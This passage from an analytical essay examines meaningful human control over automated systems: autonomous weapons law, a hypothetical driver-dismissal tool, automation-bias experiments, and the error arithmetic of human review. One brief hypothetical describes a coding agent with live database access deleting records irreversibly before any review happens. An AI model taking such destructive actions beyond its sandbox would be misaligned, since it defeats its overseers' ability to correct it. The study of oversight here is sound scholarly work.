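Horowitz and Scharre based their three elements (informed decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, and tested weapons with trained operators) on weapons that armed forces already use. They reasoned that if a definition ruled out uncontroversial weapons, it would miss whatever is new about autonomy and states wouldn't adopt it. They therefore criticised the minimum standards that Sharkey's campaign group, ICRAC, proposed in 2014. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness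 of the target area" and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

This method is biased towards old standards, some of which were low only because nothing better was possible. The fact that nobody could control a rock after throwing it doesn't justify building a munition without a radio link, because engineers can add one. Horowitz and Scharre also leave open who must exercise control: the senior commander who sets the rules of engagement, the local commander who orders an attack, or the designer.

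Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think one standard can fit every weapon. Their three reasons for involving people (catching a machine's errors, keeping someone open to punishment and respecting the victim) always apply, but how much initiative people must take depends on the weapon's purpose, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose if-then rules that assign one of Sharkey's levels of human control. For example, the rules assign a supervisor's veto to a weapon that defends only against objects, if its surroundings are predictable enough. An ability to loiter, learn or coordinate in a swarm is a reason for stricter control because it makes the weapon harder to predict.

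The levels in these rules measure only initiative. Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with understanding separately. They ask designers to make the machine's information and reasons intelligible, and they ask armed forces to teach operators the machine's limits. They don't say how much an operator must understand, or how many seconds a supervisor needs for a veto to count.

Some accounts spread control over a system's whole life. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides it among designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose the training data and the display, commanders set the area, targets and duration, and operators guide, watch and stop the weapon. The article concludes that operators in some ways have the least control of the three. Australia has described a nine-stage "system of control of weapons" that starts with law and policy and includes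 design, testing and training, according to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021).

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea outside the armed forces. It distinguishes between people who correct single outputs in real time, developers who study results over days or weeks, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. A developer with a month of data could notice that the fraud software flags mostly night drivers, a pattern the clerk would probably miss.

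Life-cycle accounts have a weakness, which is that people at each stage can rely on people at another. The Dutch government argues that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for targets located in advance, but object that control during planning leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, when civilians may arrive. A commander could follow all nine Australian stages without anyone having considered that a particular radar is near a school.

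Sterz and colleagues, who include computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, begin with the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They ask what a person would need in order to do that, and give four conditions:

1. **Causal power.** The person can do something that would avert the harm.
2. **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the risk and about which action would avert it.
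3. **Self-control.** The person can decide on that action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars may lack self-control if the job is so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
4. **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who overrides a university's admissions software to keep out applicants of colour may meet the other three conditions but fails this one.

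An overseer must meet all four criteria to be effective. The first three together make the person morally responsible, so on this account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

The list does not require a human to initiate decisions. A supervisor who reliably stopped every wrongful dismissal would meet the listed criteria even if the software proposed and started them all. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce risk, but not if each driver is owed a human decision.

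The four conditions also classify some failures oddly. A clerk whose "reject" button is disconnected has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and so lacks causal power. But a clerk who loses a bonus for rejecting flags has a real but unattractive option. If that clerk gives in, the missing condition is fitting intentions, which seems to blame the clerk's character. Sterz and colleagues list badly designed jobs among the causes of poor intentions, so they could still tell the company to change the bonus. Counting freedom from penalties as part of intervention capacity is simpler and makes clear that the company caused the problem.

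### Five hard cases

| Case | Initiative | Understanding | Intervention capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with 20 seconds per flag | High: nothing happens without a click | Low: a name and a score | Low: a "reject" button but no time to use it well |
| Supervised defensive gun | Low: the crew switch it on and it picks its targets | High for the gun, variable for the sky | High for the gun as a whole, low for a single shot |
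| Manager who knows the facts but may not overrule the software | None | High | None |
| Minefield | High when laying it, none afterwards | High for the mine, none for who will step on it | None over a blast, though engineers can clear the field |
| Coding agent whose work a programmer reviews at the end | Low: the programmer sets only the goal | Medium: the finished code but not the steps | High before release, none over lasting side effects |

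The clerk's control would not count as meaningful under any of the combined accounts. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) likewise holds that control is meaningful only if people have time to decide and to become aware of the context.

In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences such as automated guns. They regard these systems as under human control because people set the rules, switch the system on and can turn it off. Such a gun does not meet ICRAC's standards, however, because nobody has time to deliberate on each target.

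The manager clearly has no control, but someone at head office may. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is relative, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. An auditor who grades the control held by "the human", without specifying which human, could therefore give the dismissal software a good mark because of head office or a bad one because of the manager.

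An officer who lays mines along a path chooses the place and knows what sets off each mine. If the officer also knows that only enemy troops use the path, this might satisfy all of Horowitz and Scharre's elements that day. Twenty years later, a farmer steps on one of the mines. It still works as it did, but the officer's knowledge of who uses the path is out of date. Any account of meaningful human control that relies on what people knew when the weapon was deployed therefore needs a time limit. A mine that disarmed itself after two days would be much easier to justify.

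The verdict on the coding agent depends on where it works. If it changes only a sealed copy of the program, a review at the end is as good as a veto, because the changes have not affected anyone. If it can reach the live customer database, a review at the end comes too late to save records the agent has deleted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state, and that returning to one may be impossible after an irreversible action.

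Reviewers may also understand less than they think. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not in ways that would have exposed the hidden defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly.

### A checklist, an average or the weakest criterion

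Two imagined versions of the dismissal platform show how much the grading method matters. In system A, a clerk chooses which drivers to dismiss and starts each dismissal, but sees little besides fraud scores and is usually in a hurry. In system B, the software chooses the drivers and closes their accounts after a week unless a reviewer who has the trip records objects. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 1.

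| | Initiative | Understanding | Intervention | Average | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| System B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

A simple checklist can't distinguish between two cases if both give a person a decision to make, information on a screen and a way to stop a dismissal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure how well people detect and correct problems, and "not merely the presence of an approval widget". For example, a user who approves an agent's general plan can't catch a mistake in one of its detailed commands.

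A stricter checklist sets the same pass mark for every item. With a mark of 0.4, system B passes and A fails, while both fail at 0.5. This is the same as grading each system by its weakest criterion and adding a cut-off, because a system passes every item exactly when its lowest score reaches the mark.

A has the higher average because the clerk's perfect score for initiative makes up for poor understanding. A small change in the weights reverses the ranking. If initiative counts for a quarter of the total instead of a third, and the other two criteria share the rest equally, B scores 0.59 and A scores 0.55.

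Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose scoring human control over cyber weapons that choose their own targets as a weighted average. The weights, which they call illustrative, are 30% for the ability to override the weapon, 25% each for understanding and prediction, and 10% each for time to intervene and later auditing. In one of their examples, the pass mark is 0.875, which they derived by assuming an override score of about 0.93. A weapon that scores 0.6 for override and 1 for everything else would still pass, with an average of 0.88. They therefore require a separate check on each component.

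Grading by the weakest criterion avoids this problem, and there is a good argument for it when the aim is to catch mistakes. Gaube and colleagues observe that to intervene, a person must both recognise that something is wrong and be able to act. Suppose the score for understanding is the share of wrongful dismissals that the overseer can recognise, and the score for intervention is the share they can stop in time. In system A, the overseer can do both for at most 30% of wrongful dismissals, and for only 15% if the two abilities are independent. In system B, the maximum is 60%, or 42% if the abilities are independent, and the initiative scores don't affect any of these figures.

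Using the weakest score as the overall grade also has faults. A company gets no credit for improving its other scores, so a system that scored 0.4 on all three criteria would tie with B. The method also treats 0.3 for understanding as worse than 0.4 for initiative, although the two have no common unit. An examiner who marked understanding slightly more generously and gave A 0.45 would reverse the result.

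*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) instead proposes estimating how far the person is causally responsible for the outcomes. This would identify a clerk who always follows the software. But a clerk who rejected flags at random would also affect the outcomes, and would make them worse.

People's reasons for wanting control should decide which rule they use:

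- Someone who wants to catch mistakes should look at the weaker of understanding and intervention capacity, which favours B.
- Lawfulness calls for a strict checklist, because an attacker who carefully avoids aiming at civilians may still not cause them excessive harm. Different people can satisfy different items, so a planner may judge the expected harm and an operator may confirm the target.
- For responsibility, one person must have enough knowledge and enough power. The weakest-criterion rule therefore has to apply to each person separately, since an engineer who knows and a director who can act don't add up to one responsible individual.
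- Dignity requires a person to decide about the driver as an individual, and no emergency stop can make up for the lack of such a decision. Neither system does well. In B an account can close because a reviewer said nothing, and in A the clerk decides while knowing almost nothing about the driver.

An average makes sense only where strength on one criterion compensates for weakness on another, as when a company reopens wrongly closed accounts so quickly that hasty approval of a closure does little harm. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how people judge their responsibility for a drone crash, similarly suggests that limits on an overseer's knowledge and influence may matter less when the purpose is to improve performance than when it is to prevent harm. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum for each criterion that the purpose requires, and use an average only to compare systems that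 meet every minimum.

### How much control is enough

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, which is compatible with their calling an overseer "effective" when he or she is effective enough for the context. A driver's blood alcohol also varies by degree, and the law still has to set a limit. Similarly, a commander either has permission to launch a munition or does not. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how effective an overseer must be.

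Suppose two crews have identical munitions, video links and training. One attacks a radar in empty desert, and the other attacks a radar beside a school. The crews have the same amount of control, but the second needs more. The stakes should therefore change the threshold for sufficient control, but not the score for how much control a crew has.

Nayak and colleagues' pass mark for control rises from 0.875 when the likeliest civilian target has an 85% chance of being civilian to 0.98 when it is certainly civilian. No system they studied reached 0.98, but one with perfect scores would. By this measure, a state could have enough control over a cyber weapon to attack a hospital's computers. The law of armed conflict generally forbids that attack however good the control is, so high stakes sometimes call for a prohibition instead of a higher pass mark.

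High stakes don't always justify more human involvement, because a ship's officer who waits to be surer may fail to stop a missile in time. How sure someone must be before acting should depend on how much worse a mistaken action would be than a mistaken delay. If a ride-hailing platform takes an extra week to dismiss a fraudulent driver, it loses money on a few false fares, but a driver who is wrongly dismissed may lose his flat, so the platform should require strong evidence. Its managers have an interest in understating the harm of a wrongful dismissal, which is a reason for someone else to set the standard.

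### Whether the phrase is too vague to guide anyone

Many still share Horowitz and Scharre's fear that "meaningful human control" could become an empty slogan. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* says that the term's lack of clarity limits its use in making policy and law. *Meaningful human command* (2023) says that whether people can have such control over very fast weapons depends on what "meaningful" and "control" mean. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, insists on human control at every stage of a weapon's life, but accepts that the degree of control will vary with the positions states take. None of this helps an engineer decide whether to give an operator ten seconds or twenty, and an army or a company can easily declare its own control meaningful.

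Defenders can reply that law depends on vague words. Drivers must take reasonable care, and attackers must keep civilian harm proportionate, but no statute sets a safe speed for every kind of fog or says how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a tank. Judges and military lawyers apply the words case by case, and each decision makes the next one easier.

Sterz and colleagues similarly defend the vagueness of their own conditions. A factory robot might need a stop button, while it might be enough for admissions staff to be able to disregard software that assesses university applicants. The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and lists measures to take "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". Sterz and colleagues expect courts to work out what "effective" means case by case, but think the courts will need a clearer definition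 to start from.

This reply is more convincing for workplaces than for weapons. A dismissed driver can go to court, and a judge can say publicly whether 20 seconds was enough. Armed forces keep much of the evidence about their strikes secret, and few strikes reach a court. States also review new weapons themselves, so the criteria can differ between countries or change within one, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out.

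Deciding cases also can't remove every kind of unclarity. Whether 20 seconds is enough is a borderline question that a series of judgments could settle. The dispute over the defensive gun is different, because ICRAC and its critics agree about how the gun works but disagree about what human control must include. Amoroso and Tamburrini see some diplomatic value in the phrase's "constructive ambiguity", which may help states with opposing views find common ground. But if states signed a treaty that kept the ambiguity, each army could go on using its preferred interpretation.

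## Whether people use the control they are given

Suppose the ride-hailing company gives its clerk the trip records, ten minutes to review each driver and a promise not to cut anyone's bonus for rejecting flags. By almost any account, the clerk now has meaningful control over dismissals, but may still approve every flag without opening a file. A person who is able to notice and prevent a wrongful act has control, even if they fail to exercise it when needed.

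The share of flags a clerk approves is a poor guide to whether the clerk exercises control. If 2% of the software's flags on drivers are wrong and the clerk rejects 2% of flags, the clerk may have caught every mistake or none. In a real workplace, usually nobody knows which flags were wrong, so researchers run experiments in which they know the right answers and can count how many of a machine's mistakes people catch.

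Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. People also lose vigilance when they watch a machine that rarely fails, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

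### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of these problems is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate such plants partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often including emergencies.

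Emergencies demand more skill than normal operation, but automation gives operators less practice. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level in a few steps, while beginners make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the process behaves, which people learn mainly by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the job by hand.

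Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over from a computer within seconds has no time to do this.

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), citing vigilance experiments from 1950, that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some managers make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

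Her most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator can't follow the computer's calculations in real time and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it's unclear whose decision should prevail when the two disagree. This problem is less severe for the ride-hailing clerk, who can learn about things the software doesn't take into account, such as a flood.

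Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors lost skill after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so a few months of AI help may have been enough to weaken a well-established skill. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

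### Advice about targets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could change their answers. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, but didn't tell the participants.

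Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. They concluded that people become overconfident in AI when they learn a little about it, then come to understand its limits as they learn more.

Someone who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well, so changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias. The participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Deferring to a well-tested adviser is sensible for people who can barely do a task. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable people is based on very few.

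In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

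The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for this, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment also can't show how officers behave in combat.

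Cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of rounds, and civilians in 45.1%. The researchers interpret this as algorithm aversion. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so the figures may include people who already agreed with the AI.

Their historical example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes. They say its crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. The official investigation found that people had made the identification, but in both accounts the crew trusted the machine too little.

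*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with higher imagined stakes. Participants played drone operators and saw eight aerial pictures for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

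| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Right before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen. Online, people changed their minds in 67.9% of cases when the adviser was a humanoid with facial expressions and gestures, and in 65.1% when it was a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

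Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, because the robot's advice was worthless and it had told participants that it could make mistakes. But participants couldn't discover that the advice was worthless, because they never learned which answers were right. They were only about 55% confident in their own first answers, and those who changed their minds had been less confident than those who didn't. An uncertain person who believes that a partner is more competent has good reason to defer. The experiments show how much harm a bad adviser can do when people can't check its advice. They are weaker evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, in which people ignore contrary evidence in front of them.

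### Advice about job applicants

In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each read 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications were based on real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He gave some recruiters no AI and others an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or over 99% of the time, and told them which they had. The main results cover the last 32 applications.

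| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua uses a model of effort to explain how a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and investigating an application always gives the right answer but takes effort worth 0.2. If the AI is 75% likely to be right, investigating is worth 0.8 and following the AI is worth 0.75, so the recruiter investigates and makes no mistakes. If the AI is 85% likely to be right, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops investigating and 15% of the decisions are wrong.

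Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs followed it more often and spent less time on each application. The evidence that they made worse decisions is weak. The difference in accuracy could easily have been due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua found a clearer difference (p ≈ 0.05) only on a score that also factored in recruiters' confidence. His model assumes that effort guarantees the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time.

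Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. The recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have done better by following it every time. They overturned about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones per 100 applications. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost always right reached only 85% accuracy. If the aim is accuracy, their problem was algorithm aversion, and paying more attention would not necessarily have helped.

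Collins also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate. The recruiters' instructions described the AIs with different words as well as different numbers, so nobody can tell whether the words or the numbers mattered. He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

Another experiment tested whether people correct an AI that discriminates. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to choose three of five job applicants. Two applicants were white men, two were men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had matched the four qualified applicants' work histories for quality. Each participant made one choice without AI and three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The experiment produced 1,526 usable choices.

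Without AI advice, or with an AI that recommended one applicant from each group, people favoured white and non-white applicants about equally. When the AI recommended only white applicants for a high-status job, people favoured white applicants about 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white applicants, people favoured them about as strongly. When the AI's bias was more moderate, based on how real AI models had ranked similar applications, people's choices matched the AI's almost exactly. The advice sometimes swayed even people who rated it as poor.

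The study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". But people had little chance to notice the bias. The applicants were equally good, so someone who followed the AI never had to reject a better candidate. Recommending two qualified white men for one job also isn't suspicious in itself. The bias becomes visible only over many decisions, and each participant saw just three sets of recommendations. The participants were also members of the public, who had less reason than professional recruiters to look for discrimination.

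A larger experiment had a similar result. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. Their job experience evidently didn't enable them to recognise unfair advice in individual cases.

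### How a review can add errors

Gaube and colleagues, drawing on work by Markus Langer and others, treat monitoring an AI as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for signs that an output is wrong. The overseer can miss a wrong output or raise a false alarm about a right one, and a useful review has to keep both errors low.

Suppose the ride-hailing software flags 1,000 drivers for dismissal and 20 of them are innocent. A clerk reviews the flags and overturns 60% of the 20 wrong ones, but also 5% of the 980 correct ones. The clerk saves 12 innocent drivers and misses 8, and the platform keeps 49 fraudsters. The review raises the total number of errors from 20 to 57.

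The clerk doesn't seem incompetent, since most people would be pleased to catch 60% of the errors and make a mistake on only 5% of the rest. The trouble is that right flags outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right outputs the reviewer overturns. A review reduces the number of errors only if:

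*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Changing one number at a time shows what would make the review worthwhile.

| Situation | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| Clerk catches every wrong flag | 20 | 20 | 49 | 49 |
| Clerk overturns only 1% of right flags | 20 | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| Software wrong about 100 drivers | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |

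Even if the clerk caught every wrong flag, that wouldn't be enough to make the review helpful. For the review to help with the other numbers unchanged, the clerk must overturn fewer than about 1.2% of correct flags, or the software must be wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. An organisation that improves its software without improving its reviewers can therefore make a helpful review harmful.

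Telling the clerk to be more cautious about overturning flags would help, but the clerk would then miss more of the wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from how much evidence the reviewer demands before objecting. In the standard version of the theory, a clerk with the same ability who demanded the ideal amount of evidence would overturn only about four of the 1,000 flags. About three of those flags would be wrong and one right, so the number of errors would fall from 20 to between 18 and 19. A clerk who hardly ever objects may therefore appear to have automation bias while making the best possible use of the information available.

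A count of errors treats them all as equally bad. The clerk in the original example saves 12 innocent drivers from dismissal but also keeps 49 fraudsters. This is worthwhile if dismissing an innocent driver is more than about four times as bad as keeping a fraudster (49 ÷ 12 = 4.1). Most people would probably agree that it is, because the driver would lose a livelihood.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in making decisions, and the results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Many of the AI systems in these experiments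 are now out of date, and as AI improves, decisions where it is better than the person probably become more common. But the average includes many designs that did little to help people catch mistakes.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. The policies rely on checks that, on the evidence, people can't perform well. They also make faulty tools seem acceptable, because an agency can answer any complaint about the software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That person then becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame in place of whoever bought or designed the tool.

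Employers could use the same defence. Wilson told the University of Washington that in one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers behind the hiring experiment, argues that rules calling for a human in the loop don't address how an AI's bias spreads to the people who work with it. If an employer's software strongly favours one group and its recruiters follow the software, human review changes few decisions, but the employer can still cite it when criticised.

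Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight will work. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. This would prevent an agency from buying software known to be unfair and relying on a clerk to fix it.

The experiments support Green's first point, but most of them gave people little time, no independent evidence and no experience of the AI's particular mistakes. They don't show whether a person with better support could do the job. His second point depends less on the experiments, because even a good reviewer can make a bad tool look respectable if the organisation never asks whether it should be using the tool.

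### Designs that help people use their control

Training is the most obvious remedy, and Bainbridge thought it had to include practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift or, where managers would not accept this, giving them time on a simulator. The ride-hailing company could also have its clerks investigate some drivers from the trip records without seeing a fraud score. Operators cannot practise for unforeseen faults, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses.

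The training overseers need depends on their background. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers who are experts in the subject from those trained to detect AI failures. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype. The difference wasn't significant in any single comparison, however, so this is only a hint that such training works.

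Giving each reviewer fewer cases, as Sterz and colleagues suggest, helps most if the organisation selects the most doubtful ones. Suppose the company can identify the 100 most doubtful of its 1,000 flags, and these include 15 of the 20 innocent drivers. A clerk as accurate as before would clear 9 of those drivers and wrongly overturn about 4 of the 85 correct flags. Total errors would fall from 20 to about 15, instead of rising to 57. However, the other five innocent drivers would lose their accounts without anyone reviewing their cases.

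Another way to keep people alert is to plant errors. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The screeners know that some of the weapons they see are tests, and they learn straight away whether they have caught one. The ride-hailing company could mix invented flags with the real ones and tell each clerk the result.

Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if managers artificially made it fail more often. She cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer. Deliberately planted test errors avoid some of this problem if people know that they aren't failures of the real system. They would be too dangerous in a live missile defence, where a crew might fire at a planted target or mistake a real missile for a test, so crews have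 to practise on simulators or in exercises.

People can also make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues recommend giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI. But in their own experiments and the aircraft experiments, participants gave an answer before they received any advice, and many still abandoned it. Answering first seems to offer little protection to people who have no way to check their answer. It may be more useful for a clerk who has read the trip records and can say why the flag is wrong.

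A first judgement also creates a record. If the clerk decides independently that a driver is innocent and the software disagrees, the company can send the case to a second reviewer instead of letting the clerk quietly defer to the software. This takes more time per case, so it suits a small number of difficult cases better than a thousand flags a day.

Planted errors can also supply the evidence that Green asks for. If clerks catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The company also needs to know how often clerks overturn correct flags, which it can estimate by thoroughly investigating a large sample of real cases. This estimate has to be more precise because, in the earlier example, the review reduces the number of errors if clerks overturn 1% of correct flags but increases it if they overturn 2%.

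## Human judgement and control in rules on weapons

The ride-hailing company can test whether its clerks catch errors by planting some among the flags, but an army can't do that with real strikes. Rules on weapons therefore mostly concern what people must judge before an attack and what they must be able to do during it. Humanitarian law already imposes such duties, although it has no rule specifically about autonomy. The American military added its own policy in 2012, and in September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons.

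### What humanitarian law asks of attackers

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible;
- refrain from attacking if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate;
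- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

The United States, Israel and Türkiye haven't joined the treaty, but its core duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm still bind them as customary law.

Nobody could perform these duties without some control, though the article doesn't mention it. To verify a target and weigh the expected harm, the commander must understand what the munition will attack and what is likely to be nearby. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. To cancel an attack, somebody also needs a way to stop it.

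The law requires intervention only where it is feasible, and the duty to cancel an attack applies only once the relevant facts become apparent. Artillery crews can't call back a shell, and nobody thinks that makes artillery unlawful. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the munition may fly for two hours, so the commander's judgement at launch has to cover many more possible events.

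Article 57 also doesn't require a person to choose or approve each target. Of the three criteria for control, the law most clearly requires understanding. It requires the capacity to intervene where that is feasible, and human initiative at least in the decision to attack.

A machine can't take over these duties, because they bind only states, the parties to a conflict and individuals. A commander can still use a machine to perform them, just as a fighter pilot uses radar to verify a target. This is harder with proportionality, which involves comparing unlike things, such as the lives of a family and the value of a radar. A commander can make that comparison in advance only for situations they can foresee.

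### Judgment in the American directive

US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, and the amount may differ greatly between a gun defending a ship from missiles and a munition searching for radars.

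The directive also requires the military to test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although some supervised defensive systems are exempt.

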